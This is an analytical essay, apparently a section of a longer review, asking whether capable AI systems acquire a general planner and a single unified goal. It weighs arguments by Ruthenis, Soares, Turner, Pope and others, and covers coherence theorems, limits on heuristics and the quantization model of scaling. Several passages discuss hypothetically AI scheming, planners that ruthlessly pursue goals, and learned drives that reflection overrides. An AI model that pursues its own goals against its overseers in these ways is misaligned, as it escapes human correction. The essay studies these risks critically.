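In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Ruthenis makes the stronger claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. (He notes that he doesn't speak for Yudkowsky or Soares, who disagree with some of his framing.) He compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program, given enough time and memory. A machine either has this property or lacks it, and even some very simple machines have it.

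Discussing the essay, he said the system must be able to build a model of any new environment and must have an algorithm that can plan with any model it builds. An animal that tastes an unfamiliar fruit simultaneously learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it. But a person can hear the rules of a new game and work out some tactics before playing it.

Ruthenis thought the language models of 2023 had neither ingredient in full. When told that a nonsense word equals −1 and asked for three plus that word, such a model answers 2, although it has surely never seen the word used as a variable. He explained this with a module that has an empty slot for a variable's name. Above it he imagined a module for solving equations, then one for mathematical reasoning, and similar trees for physics and literary analysis. On this account, the model can fill the slots in a vast number of combinations, but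 only training can add a new module. He granted that a big enough tree might eventually amount to general intelligence, though perhaps only with prohibitive resources. He therefore expected diminishing returns from larger trees, but left open whether there is a limit to what they can do.

According to Ruthenis, a system can also cross the threshold without anyone noticing, because the new planner may have little computation to work with and the older heuristics may overrule it most of the time. Such a system looks like one with no general planner. He treats this as a reason for alarm, and it may be, but it also makes his theory very hard to test in the period when testing would be most useful.

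One critic accepted that universality might be a threshold and denied that much follows from it. The complexity and generality of a system's heuristics can increase smoothly, and at some point the total is enough to count as universal. Another commenter offered the sum of a geometric series as a better model. If each term is *r* times the one before and the first term is *a*, then for *r* below 1 the sum is *a*/(1 − *r*):

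| *r* | sum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2*a* |
| 0.6 | 2.5*a* |
| 0.7 | 3.3*a* |
| 0.8 | 5*a* |
| 0.9 | 10*a* |
| 1 | no limit |

One could read *r* as the average number of useful further ideas that each of a system's ideas produces. If *r* is below 1, every chain of thought eventually ends. At 1, a chain can keep going, which is roughly what Ruthenis means when he says that a general intelligence becomes self-sustaining. This model has a true threshold, but the returns rise steeply well before it, so observers would have some warning.

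A third critic pointed out that engineers have had Turing-complete computers for decades and have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways. The theoretical extreme is AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using every computable model of its environment. Practical approximations of AIXI have advanced AI much less than learning from data has. Ruthenis answered that planning with self-invented abstractions is a further and harder ability. That may be true, but then the threshold is no longer as simple as Turing-completeness, and the analogy is much weaker.

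### Long tasks and wanting

Soares connects planning to motivation in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argued that language models' apparent lack of wants and their poor performance on long tasks, such as large engineering projects, were more or less the same fact. He was answering people who took the apparent lack of wants as evidence against earlier fears about AI.

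He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects keep running into surprises, and a system that changes its target after each surprise won't reliably finish. So a system that does finish will look from the outside like it wants something.

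Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to be tenacious, in a way we would call wanting. The AI needn't feel anything to be tenacious, just as the mind described in the book's online supplement investigates oddities without feeling curious.

Some evidence suggests that adaptability matters for long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering problems. The results are preliminary, and abilities in AI models tend to rise together anyway.

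Critics of the post, including Paul Christiano, objected that a system can be very good at working out which action would produce the most of some outcome without wanting that outcome. If the system works just as hard towards a different outcome when asked about that one, the target came from the question. A language model connected to tools and repeatedly asked for "a way to get X in light of all the obstacles" could finish long tasks this way. One defender replied that such a system would be very safe but would still count as wanting things. The critics also questioned one of Soares's examples, a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. An author can plan the plot first and then plant the hints, and neither step seems to need unusual persistence.

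Ngo had imagined something similar in 2021, a planner that only writes plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky replied that it makes no obvious difference to safety whether a superintelligence sends its designs straight to a laboratory or has people retype them. Ngo then suggested a planner that makes plans for situations it isn't in. Yudkowsky thought this might be somewhat safer but warned that it would be one line of code away from the dangerous kind, because someone could give it the real world as its next hypothetical case. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly argues that the danger lies in the search for powerful plans, not in the agent that acts on them. These are good reasons to fear careless use of a planner, but they don't show that the planner would have a goal of its own.

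### The weakest step

The move from needing a planner to having a unified goal is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose Soares is right that finishing a long task takes a steady target. This gives us the first of these statements, while a unified goal requires the second:

- For every task, there is some goal that the system pursues throughout.
- There is some goal that the system pursues throughout every task.

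The first doesn't imply the second, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean we all have the same one. A builder can overcome every obstacle to finishing one kitchen in May and another in June. If the builder never skimps on the May kitchen to make the June one go better, these are two separate goals, like the drives of the household robot that planned.

Ruthenis accepts part of this. He holds that every step of general reasoning needs some objective, but that general intelligence can take any objective and doesn't need a fixed one. This leaves open what would unify the system's goals.

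### Whether the planner takes control

Ruthenis thinks the planner does much of this by working out what the drives are for. In his example, someone camping in a forest hears crunching noises at night and is suddenly alert. At first the reaction is only a reflex. Later the camper works out that it protects against ambush, and can use that knowledge in ways the reflex could not, such as not camping beside a noisy waterfall, teaching a child what to listen for, or noticing the equivalent of a crunching noise in office politics.

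The next stage is to combine such purposes. Avoiding ambushes, running from fights one can't win and living where there is plenty of prey all help one to stay alive, so the camper adopts staying alive as a goal. Ruthenis expects the process to continue until one overall goal has absorbed all the purposes it can. The old drives still fire, but the camper can override them. In a forest that the camper knows has no predators, the camper feels alarm and ignores it. A drive to protect people might also fail, because it recognises only familiar kinds of harm and the planner can invent unfamiliar ones.

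Turner did not see why the drives would lose control. He thinks planning machinery probably develops under the control of heuristics, and that broad drives such as going home or making people happy carry over well to new situations. Ruthenis later dropped the idea that drives would choose to merge, and argued instead that training favours a mind with one overall objective because such a mind can build whatever heuristics it needs. Turner distrusts arguments of this kind, which appeal to selection without giving a mechanism.

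Turner seems to me to have the stronger argument here. If planning always needs an objective, as Ruthenis himself says, then the planner has no objective of its own to impose. In the forest without predators, the wish for a night's sleep overrides the alarm through the planner. So drives that can use the planner may well override drives that can't. This would make the system more unified, but several drives could share the planner for a long time.

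### Reflection and trade between shards

A system that can examine itself may notice that its drives conflict and decide to rewrite them. Soares made this central to his reply to the diamond story. He pointed out that many human values apply only in a narrow range of situations. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb that kills as many. Someone who notices this inconsistency might conclude that distant people matter as much as nearby ones, or that nearby people matter as little as distant ones.

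How an AI makes its drives consistent can determine whom it helps. Suppose its drive to help people has a strength of 1 when the person is in sight and 0.1 when the person is far away, while its drive to save effort has a strength of 0.5 everywhere. It will make an effort for someone in the room but not for someone abroad. If it removes the inconsistency by raising the 0.1 to 1, it will help both. If it lowers the 1 to 0.1, it will help neither. Both changes start from the same drives and produce a consistent ranking.

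A stronger drive doesn't always outlast a weaker one, either. Soares gave the example of a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. On reflection, the person may keep the unease and lose the love of mocking. He also doubted that an AI trained around diamonds would care mainly about diamonds, because the tasks that teach it to think would give it many other drives, such as one for understanding the world.

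Turner replied that strong shards would protect themselves. An AI that cares mainly about diamonds can foresee that adopting a goal without diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it won't adopt such a goal. He agreed that a shard can disappear, but thought this happens in understandable ways, such as when it directly opposes other powerful shards. Shards that merely compete for resources can trade. Suppose one comet could supply 10 tonnes of diamonds or 2 of staples, and another could supply 3 of diamonds or 9 of staples. If each shard gets half of each comet, the diamond shard ends up with 6.5 tonnes of diamonds and the staple shard with 5.5 tonnes of staples. If the diamond shard takes the first comet and the staple shard takes the second, they get 10 and 9 tonnes.

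Turner accepts that a shard can only bargain while it is active, and says it must be active across a broad range of thoughts during reflection to survive. A drive that the AI learned from rewards in mazes may be inactive while the AI considers how to redesign itself. One commenter expected drives closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a taste for power, to have an advantage then. Another suggested treating reflection as one more context and rewarding the AI for reaching good conclusions in it, which might work if its trainers could tell whether those conclusions were sincere or just convenient.

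Soares makes a good case that a drive's strength in training is a poor guide to whether it survives reflection. But neither he nor Turner shows that a capable system must keep reflecting until its values are consistent. Many very able people can examine their own values and yet remain inconsistent all their lives. An AI might be able to edit its own mind, though, which people can't do.

### What coherence theorems prove

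Another argument for unity is that agents with inconsistent preferences can be led into avoidable losses. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge them a penny for each swap until they have what they started with and less money. *Coherence theorems* are supposed to generalise this by showing that an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it maximised expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

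Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that this implies almost nothing about behaviour. If a utility function can score entire histories of the world, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches forever maximises the function that gives 1 to the history in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to every other. The usual reply is that developers select systems for results and won't build or keep a robot that twitches, so the relevant preferences are about outcomes in the world. That is reasonable, but the argument then relies on developers' choices to establish what the theorem was supposed to establish.

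The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that the theorems assume *completeness*, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone might prefer a large juice to a small one, yet have no settled preference between either juice and an hour with a friend. This isn't indifference, because if they were exactly indifferent between the hour and the small juice, they would prefer the large juice to the hour. Such a person seems open to a bad deal, since they could swap the large juice for the hour and then the hour for the small juice. Thornley answers that they can avoid this loss, without ranking the juices against the hour, by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down.

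John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent like this could often do better by filling the gaps in its preferences. Suppose its drives for juice and company can each block a change. Half the opportunities would raise juice by 3 points and lower company by 1, and the other half would do the reverse. Every opportunity is blocked, so both drives stay at zero. If the agent instead commits beforehand to accepting all of them, each drive gains an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point per opportunity. This commitment makes the agent trade juice against company at a fixed rate, so its preferences become more complete.

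This reply gives a plausible reason for drives to merge, and it fits Turner's account of shards that trade. But it doesn't restore the theorem, because Thornley's agent isn't making a mistake if it declines to merge its drives. Drives will merge only if they can foresee the gains and commit to merging, and if the gains are worth the effort.

Yudkowsky's argument in the debate relied less on theorems than on the difficulty of the tasks. He said that a system under pressure to do hard enough things has to stop working against itself, and that many paths from there lead to the same outcome. Ngo answered that people are full of inconsistencies, so AIs only a little more capable than people may be too. Yudkowsky thought the inconsistencies already start to fade among the most brilliant people, and gave the example of John von Neumann, who helped to develop utility theory. But von Neumann is only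 one person, and we can't infer from his achievements how consistent his own life was.

### The argument from competition

Developers may give AI unified goals even if training alone wouldn't. Steven Byrnes, in a critical review of Soares's post, observed that investors see a model's failure to pursue long-term goals on its own as a defect to fix, even though people worried about AI find it a relief. If a more goal-directed system earns more, developers will replace a loosely organised one with it, regardless of the first system's preferences.

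The strongest pressure towards general planning and unified goals probably comes from the cost of supervision. One commenter compared present-day agents to short-sighted employees whose manager keeps directing them to the next task. Suppose such an agent costs $10 a day to run and needs $50 of a manager's time, while an agent that can direct itself costs $20 and needs no manager. The first agent is cheaper to run but costs three times as much in total. As AI does more of the routine work, the remaining human attention makes up a larger share of the total cost.

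But customers pay for persistence on their own tasks. An AI with a lasting goal of its own would weigh each customer's job against that goal, and customers who noticed would consider it a worse product. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who commented on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, made the related point that we like other people to follow rules because it makes them easier to trust, and we accept some loss of competence in return. Byrnes also thought that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, with integrity winning when the two conflict. Such an AI might well have a unified goal without pursuing it ruthlessly.

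Competition therefore favours goals that last as long as the job. An agent that fixes software may need a goal for only an afternoon and can have a different one the next morning. But an AI that runs a company for ten years has one job that covers nearly every situation it meets, so its goal for that job is almost the same as a single goal for everything it does. Byrnes notes that we could choose not to build such systems and keep people in charge of long-term decisions, although everyone who did so would have to keep paying human managers.

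## Whether anyone has named a limit on heuristic competence

Yudkowsky and Ruthenis think that heuristics stop being enough at some point before the hardest tasks. Someone who expects heuristics to keep working could deny this outright, predict instead that each further gain will be harder to achieve, or not address the question. Pope, Belrose, Turner and Hanson do some of each in their writing, which also includes two passages that describe limits without calling them that.

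### What the optimists have written

Pope comes nearest to denying that such a limit exists. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* he says he is much more bullish than Yudkowsky about current methods reaching general AI, and he gives no level at which they would stop. He does expect progress to be harder in research than in games. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because a computer can play and score as many games of Go as anyone likes. Nobody can generate a million scientific advances on demand, each with a score for its usefulness, so human-written examples are much harder to replace in research. That is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't imply that progress will stop.

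The same essay makes it unclear whether Pope is defending heuristics at all. He cites an experiment that gave language models the same task data after different amounts of pretraining. The models with less pretraining relied on shallow heuristics and memorisation, while those with more pretraining learned broader generalisations. If that trend continues, larger models will stop relying on shallow heuristics, so a limit on those heuristics needn't worry Pope. But if "heuristic" then covers whatever a larger model learns, the claim that heuristics have no limit rules out very little.

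Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities grew rapidly once people passed more of their learning on to the next generation. AI systems already keep what they learn in training, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump. He may be right, but a system that improves smoothly can still reach a limit.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope write that an AI "simply learns a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics". They list as open questions which learned patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations and how these patterns will affect long-running agents. They also argue that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, and that scheming would be hard for such networks because it needs chains of if-then reasoning. If so, debugging a large program should also be hard for them, since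 it needs the same kind of reasoning.

Belrose and Pope describe their other limit, also without labelling it as one, in an example about a hospital. A language model proposes plans for an operation, and a learned classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the model proposes a huge number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect the chosen plan to exploit flaws in the classifier, for instance by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They find this reassuring because endless cleaning isn't a plot against anyone, but the plan is also useless to the hospital. A learned classifier is reliable only for plans somewhat like those it was trained on, and beyond that point more search makes the results worse.

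Robin Hanson's theory of progress doesn't require a limit on heuristic competence. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that intelligence depends mainly on having many tools, none fully general, and that the more specific ones provide most of the value. After AlphaGo Zero, he expected researchers to find more simple, general tools but doubted that these would be enough. Software solves most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and he thought the main difficulty was managing that complexity. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. That now looks much too slow, but it was at least a testable prediction about pace.

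In Turner's diamond story, heuristics develop the ability to plan, so they don't reach a limit. The place to look for a limit on heuristics that never develop this ability is the gap he acknowledged to Kokotajlo between simple rules and shards that can reflect and negotiate.

### What a transformer can compute and what training finds

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces the next fragment of text. This limit makes Belrose and Pope's remark about if-then chains plausible. But a language model can carry out more steps over several passes, because it can read what it has already written. It can write down an intermediate result, use it in the next pass, and continue for as long as it has room, much as a person with pencil and paper can multiply numbers too long to multiply in their head.

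*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, cites two papers on what transformers can compute. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in principle compute anything a computer can, if it has unlimited room for its notes. So expressive power, the range of things a network could compute with suitable weights, sets no limit, although training still has to find those weights.

Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. These networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on new images, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training found weights that did equally well on the training examples and scored 98.5% on new ones. The good and bad weights were often close together. The network design allowed both results,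 and only the training procedure determined which one occurred.

This also weakens Ruthenis's comparison between general intelligence and Turing-completeness. Even a weak chatbot's design allows universal computation, so whatever the chatbot lacks must be something training hasn't put into its weights.

### Five ways heuristics could run out

A system may have no heuristic for a rare situation, which is a limit on *coverage*. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes a diagnostic program from the 1970s. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers down as hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out everything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. More interviews of the same kind wouldn't have helped, so this was a true ceiling. Networks that learn from examples avoid this particular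 ceiling.

A coverage limit shows up as errors that cluster in rare cases and go away when trainers add examples of those cases. Adding examples usually brings diminishing returns, because each further case is rarer than the last. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly treats missing data mainly as a possible cause of delay. Expertise in thousands of specific fields requires data from those fields, and limited data is already reducing the gains from pretraining.

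Coverage becomes a limit on competence if nobody can collect the data, or if the world changes faster than developers can retrain the system. If new kinds of case come to make up 10% of a job over a year, a system retrained once a year will lack heuristics for an average of 5% of its cases. With monthly retraining, the average falls to about 0.4%. The limit here depends on how fast the system can learn, which its existing heuristics can't change, however many it has.

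*Composition* is the problem that errors accumulate over long chains of steps. A system with a 5% chance of error at each step has an even chance of completing about 14 steps without an error. That rises to 69 steps if the error rate falls to 1%, and to 693 at 0.1%. In *LLM Generality*, the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken use this reasoning to argue that poor performance on long tasks is only a reliability problem, which scaling will improve. The sign of a composition limit is that the chance of success drops by the same factor with every added step, even though each step is easy by itself. Composition sets a ceiling only if the error rate per step stops falling.

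How many steps a system can complete depends heavily on whether it notices its mistakes. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten, a 5% error rate is effectively 0.5%, and the system has an even chance of completing 138 steps. A limit on *self-correction* exists where nothing detects that the wrong heuristic is active. The household robot with three rules, for example, would keep putting cups into solvent all day. A system with this limit would carry on confidently after visible failure but do well as soon as someone pointed out the faulty step. A heuristic can also do the checking ("if the cup is dissolving, stop"), though checks miss some cases too. In Pope's own proposal for copying a strawberry, people supervise the many steps of research, so the system needn't catch every mistake itself.

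Some problems may require something that no combination of known skills provides. This limit on *novelty* is the hardest to test, because nobody has a list of a network's skills, and a critic can redescribe any success as a recombination. The best evidence for this limit would be a problem that a model keeps failing, although it can do every apparent part and people with the same background knowledge succeed. Human history doesn't settle the matter. The path from handaxes to nuclear power suggests a general ability to go beyond what one has learned, but it took thousands of generations of accumulated culture, and the planners of the moon landings hired engineers who had already built rockets.

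The last limit is *resource use*. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge's argument that full generality takes a lot of resources, because a system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal needs it. This favours heuristics when there are few tasks. But if a general procedure takes as many resources as a thousand rules, it becomes more efficient when a job needs more than a thousand. Near that point, developers would probably gain more by letting a model search longer than by training it further. This limits how much of the work heuristics do, but not necessarily how capable the whole system can be. A reader of Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed out that in systems like AlphaGo, heuristics guide a search and training turns the results into better heuristics, which then guide further search. So a system that has started to rely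 on search may also acquire heuristics faster.

### The people who do name limits

People who think heuristic competence will stall have been more specific than the optimists. François Chollet distinguishes having skills from acquiring them efficiently. In each of the ARC puzzles he created, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The puzzles require very little knowledge, and in 2024 language models were bad at them. Chollet told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that a large enough store of skills might automate many jobs and would be sufficient in a world that never changed. In a changing world, he said, a system also has to master new things from very little data, and he didn't think memorising more skills would give it that ability.

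Patel replied that generalisation might just be enough interpolation between known examples. He mentioned a Google model that had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet answered that a model that could really learn like that could also solve his simple puzzles, which made his view unusually testable.

Chollet was wrong about how long the puzzles would last. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, has since verified a score of 98% on the original set. But the models that solved them reason at length before answering, rather than just giving the first answer that training has made likely. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models couldn't. So he may have been right that heuristics alone had a limit but have overestimated how hard it would be to get past it. More recently he has suggested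 that intelligence itself has an optimum, just as a ball can only get so round, which would limit planners as well.

*LLM Generality* followed a similar course. Its author was impressed that language models failed at rearranging coloured blocks when researchers disguised the problem with strange words. A few months later, the author wrote that the results of o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, should make people significantly more confident that language models can reason generally. The disguise had also been unfair, because it used phrases in which one object "feasts" another, and the most heavily disguised problems would have baffled most people.

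Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, has made claims of different strengths. According to *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, he coined the phrase about deep learning hitting a wall in March 2022 and argued in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. Evidence of diminishing returns doesn't establish a wall, which would be a ceiling. *LLM Generality* describes a recurring pattern, in Marcus's writing and elsewhere, in which people claim that language models can never do something and the next version does it. Marcus remains sceptical that language models are a route to general intelligence, and he could be right even if models had passed every specific limit he named.

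Before leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that learn how actions change the world and plan accordingly. Transformer reports mixed evidence on whether language models already learn something similar. A small model trained only on Othello moves formed an internal picture of the board. Another model learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map was full of impossible streets. A driver with that map would do well until a road closed, so this looks like a gap in coverage that ordinary driving would hide. Transformer still counts LeCun among the leading researchers who think scaling is a dead end.

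Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, compares language models to a very dense net that always has small holes. The comparison fits diminishing returns better than a limit, because the holes keep shrinking, but they could still amount to a limit if the most important discoveries lie in them. His company says that its system, which adds symbolic reasoning to a language model, designed a strong, light sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When the writer and editor at the publication Transformer gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, the result looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

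In a 2025 "bear case", Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to general intelligence. This fits his earlier view that only training can give a model a new module. He therefore belongs to two camps, since he expects present systems to stall and a general planner to arrive by some other route.

The most confident version of the stall view is a late-2025 essay on "frozen skills", which puts the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Its best argument is about the speed of learning. AlphaStar first imitated human games, then needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league in StarCraft. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of play, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Some top players thought that people later worked out how to beat it and that it couldn't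 adapt to them. However, developers can copy a trained network any number of times, so the slow learning has to happen only once.

The essay's author also asked why no language model had produced a single correct, new idea in any academic field. That argument no longer holds, because language models have since helped produce new mathematical results, some with computer-checked proofs. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* likewise claims that language models have made no progress on six basic problems, including reliability and hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller and smaller steps). Transformer reports that frontier models are getting better at hierarchical planning, although they are still often unreliable on long tasks.

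The stall view also depends on the missing ingredient being hard to find, a premise its holders don't always defend. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that general AI still needs one or two big ideas. One commenter on *LLM Generality* observed that if present models lack some crucial ingredient, smaller systems that have it might be competitive, and very powerful AI could then arrive sooner than people expect from scaling.

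### The burden of proof

In the discussion of *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, an optimist expected capabilities to scale fairly smoothly, with developers fixing what was missing in each generation of models. A critic replied that this amounted to inferring that a sharp change will never happen because none has happened yet, though they admitted this reading was uncharitable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the opposite complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, that they explain away the good behaviour of today's chatbots by arguing that a model trained to imitate people would seem friendly whatever its motives.

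We can predict the next few years of progress without proving that no ceiling exists, but the record supports a forecast of "no ceiling soon" much better than one of "no ceiling ever". Suppose you initially put the chance of a ceiling at 50%, spread equally over the next ten doublings of computing power. Five doublings without a ceiling would rule out half of that 50%, leaving a 25/75, or one in three, chance of a ceiling in the remaining five. Each failed prediction of a ceiling should lower our confidence that one exists, but it takes many of them to justify ignoring the possibility.

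Someone who names a specific limit has more to prove, but also gives others a claim to test. Hanson's estimate of centuries was specific enough to test, and so was his relatively favourable view of Cyc, a project to build AI from a vast database of logically connected facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats the disagreement over Cyc as easily decided in Yudkowsky's favour. But Cyc's failure is evidence against entering knowledge by hand, and much weaker evidence against learned heuristics.

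A view that doesn't state a limit on competence can still be tested if it predicts a pattern of failure. Pope expected odd gaps to persist as models improved, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts superhuman insight alongside errors that few people would make, sometimes within one field. These predictions are too easy to confirm, because almost any system is better at some tasks than others. The heuristics view should also predict where the errors will occur, namely where examples are scarce and attempts can't be scored automatically.

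The evidence so far fits this pattern fairly well. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to training on tasks with checkable answers, and reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations where no move is clearly right. A general planner trained the same way might show the same gap for a while, since it would also have to learn what counts as success. But if models became as good at open-ended research as they are at checkable mathematics, without a comparable supply of examples or scores to learn from, accumulated heuristics would be a poor explanation of their ability.

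## What an accumulation of skills predicts about scaling

Pope expected capability to rise smoothly, but neither he nor the other optimists derived how fast it should rise as a system accumulates heuristics. The closest thing to a derivation comes from research on scaling laws. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the fragment that came next. Average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and parameters (the network's adjustable weights), even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the smooth curve is the sum of many small, sudden steps.

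### A list of skills in order of use

The model starts from a long list of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which Michaud and colleagues call *quanta*. A network has either learned a given skill or it hasn't. Text calls for some skills far more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first. The remaining assumption is that frequency falls as a power of a skill's rank on the list. If p(k) is the share of predictions that need the skill in place k, then

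p(k) ∝ 1/k^(a+1)

where a is a positive number that depends on the data. With a = 0.5, text needs the fourth skill an eighth as often as the first, and the hundredth skill a thousandth as often.

Suppose that each prediction needs one skill, and that lacking it always costs the same amount of loss. A network with the first n skills then does badly only on predictions that need a later one. Adding up p(k) over all the later skills gives a total roughly proportional to 1/n^a, so

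remaining loss ∝ 1/n^a

"Remaining" loss here means loss above the level a network would reach if it had every skill. That level isn't zero, because nobody can know which word a writer will choose.

With a = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in skills cuts the remaining loss to a tenth. A network with the 100 most common skills lacks the right skill for about 7.6% of predictions. With 10,000 skills the figure is about 0.8%, and with a million it is about 0.08%. Returns diminish severely, since the first tenfold reduction takes 9,900 new skills and the second takes 990,000. But every new skill still removes some loss, and with enough skills the remaining loss gets arbitrarily close to zero.

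If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and the remaining loss falls as 1/N^a. The number of skills grows more slowly with data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, the number of skills it can learn from D examples is proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the remaining loss falls as 1/D^(a/(a+1)). With a = 0.5, learning a hundred times as many skills takes a hundred times as many parameters but a thousand times as much data, because the rarest new skill appears one-thousandth as often as the rarest old one.

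The quantization model predicts no ceiling because it assumes that the list of skills never ends and that the network can learn every skill on it. If one in ten skills, spread evenly through the list, were impossible for the network to learn, the remaining loss would level off at a tenth of its starting value. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quantization model to cover expressive power and uses it to explain why a more expressive design might learn more efficiently.

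The derivation also has no bearing on goals. Loss depends only on how well a network predicts text, and a network could use the same skills to serve one lasting goal, a dozen context-bound drives or no goal at all. The quanta needn't be heuristics either. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact or implement an algorithm, and they point out that memorising sums becomes very inefficient once the numbers are large enough. A network that learns to add instead has learned a general procedure. A search procedure could also be a quantum, so evidence for the quantization model is evidence that networks accumulate skills, which is compatible with their being unified planners.

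### Evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset they built to match their assumptions. It contains 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow the power law. In each subtask, the network receives a string of 100 ones and zeros and has to determine whether three particular positions contain an odd number of ones. Each subtask has its own three positions, and extra inputs indicate which subtask to perform. The networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while average loss fell smoothly. So this mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data has this structure.

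Even here the exponents didn't all match. The theory predicted that loss would fall with training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The model assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn, which makes sense only for the simplest training algorithm, and Michaud and colleagues had used a more elaborate one.

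Their evidence from real language models is much messier. They used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. Loss fell as a power of model size across the first six models, with an exponent of 0.083, and they left out the largest model because it didn't fit the trend. At that exponent, halving the loss would take more than 4,000 times as many parameters, so the value of 0.5 in the example above is generous.

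On some individual fragments of text, loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most predictions depend on many skills at once. That explanation makes the hypothesis consistent with the results but harder to test, since almost any gradual curve could be the sum of enough small steps. They admit that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

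They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model and grouped together those that would change the same weights in further training, assuming that such predictions rely on the same mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. This is weak evidence for the theory, because when they tried the method on the artificial task, where the true exponent was 1.4, it gave about 1.1, an error larger than the gap between 1.24 and 1.08.

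Later experiments support parts of the model. If networks learn skills in a fixed order, different models should learn them in much the same order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in very similar orders, even when they had trained on quite different text. The average rank correlation across 45 pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The orders were much less similar when based on when each model reached a given share of its own best score.

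The same experiment counts against treating skills as independent. Some of the tasks combined simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the *-ing* form and capital letters. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task was learned no earlier than its parts, so the order seems to depend on prerequisites as well as frequency. In 19 cases it was learned before one of its parts, and in three before both, which suggests that a network can sometimes learn a combined task without first learning every part. Liu and colleagues could also use progress on tasks with similar internal representations to predict how a combined task would develop. Their predictions were much less accurate when they used only simple tasks, so combining skills may partly be a separate skill.

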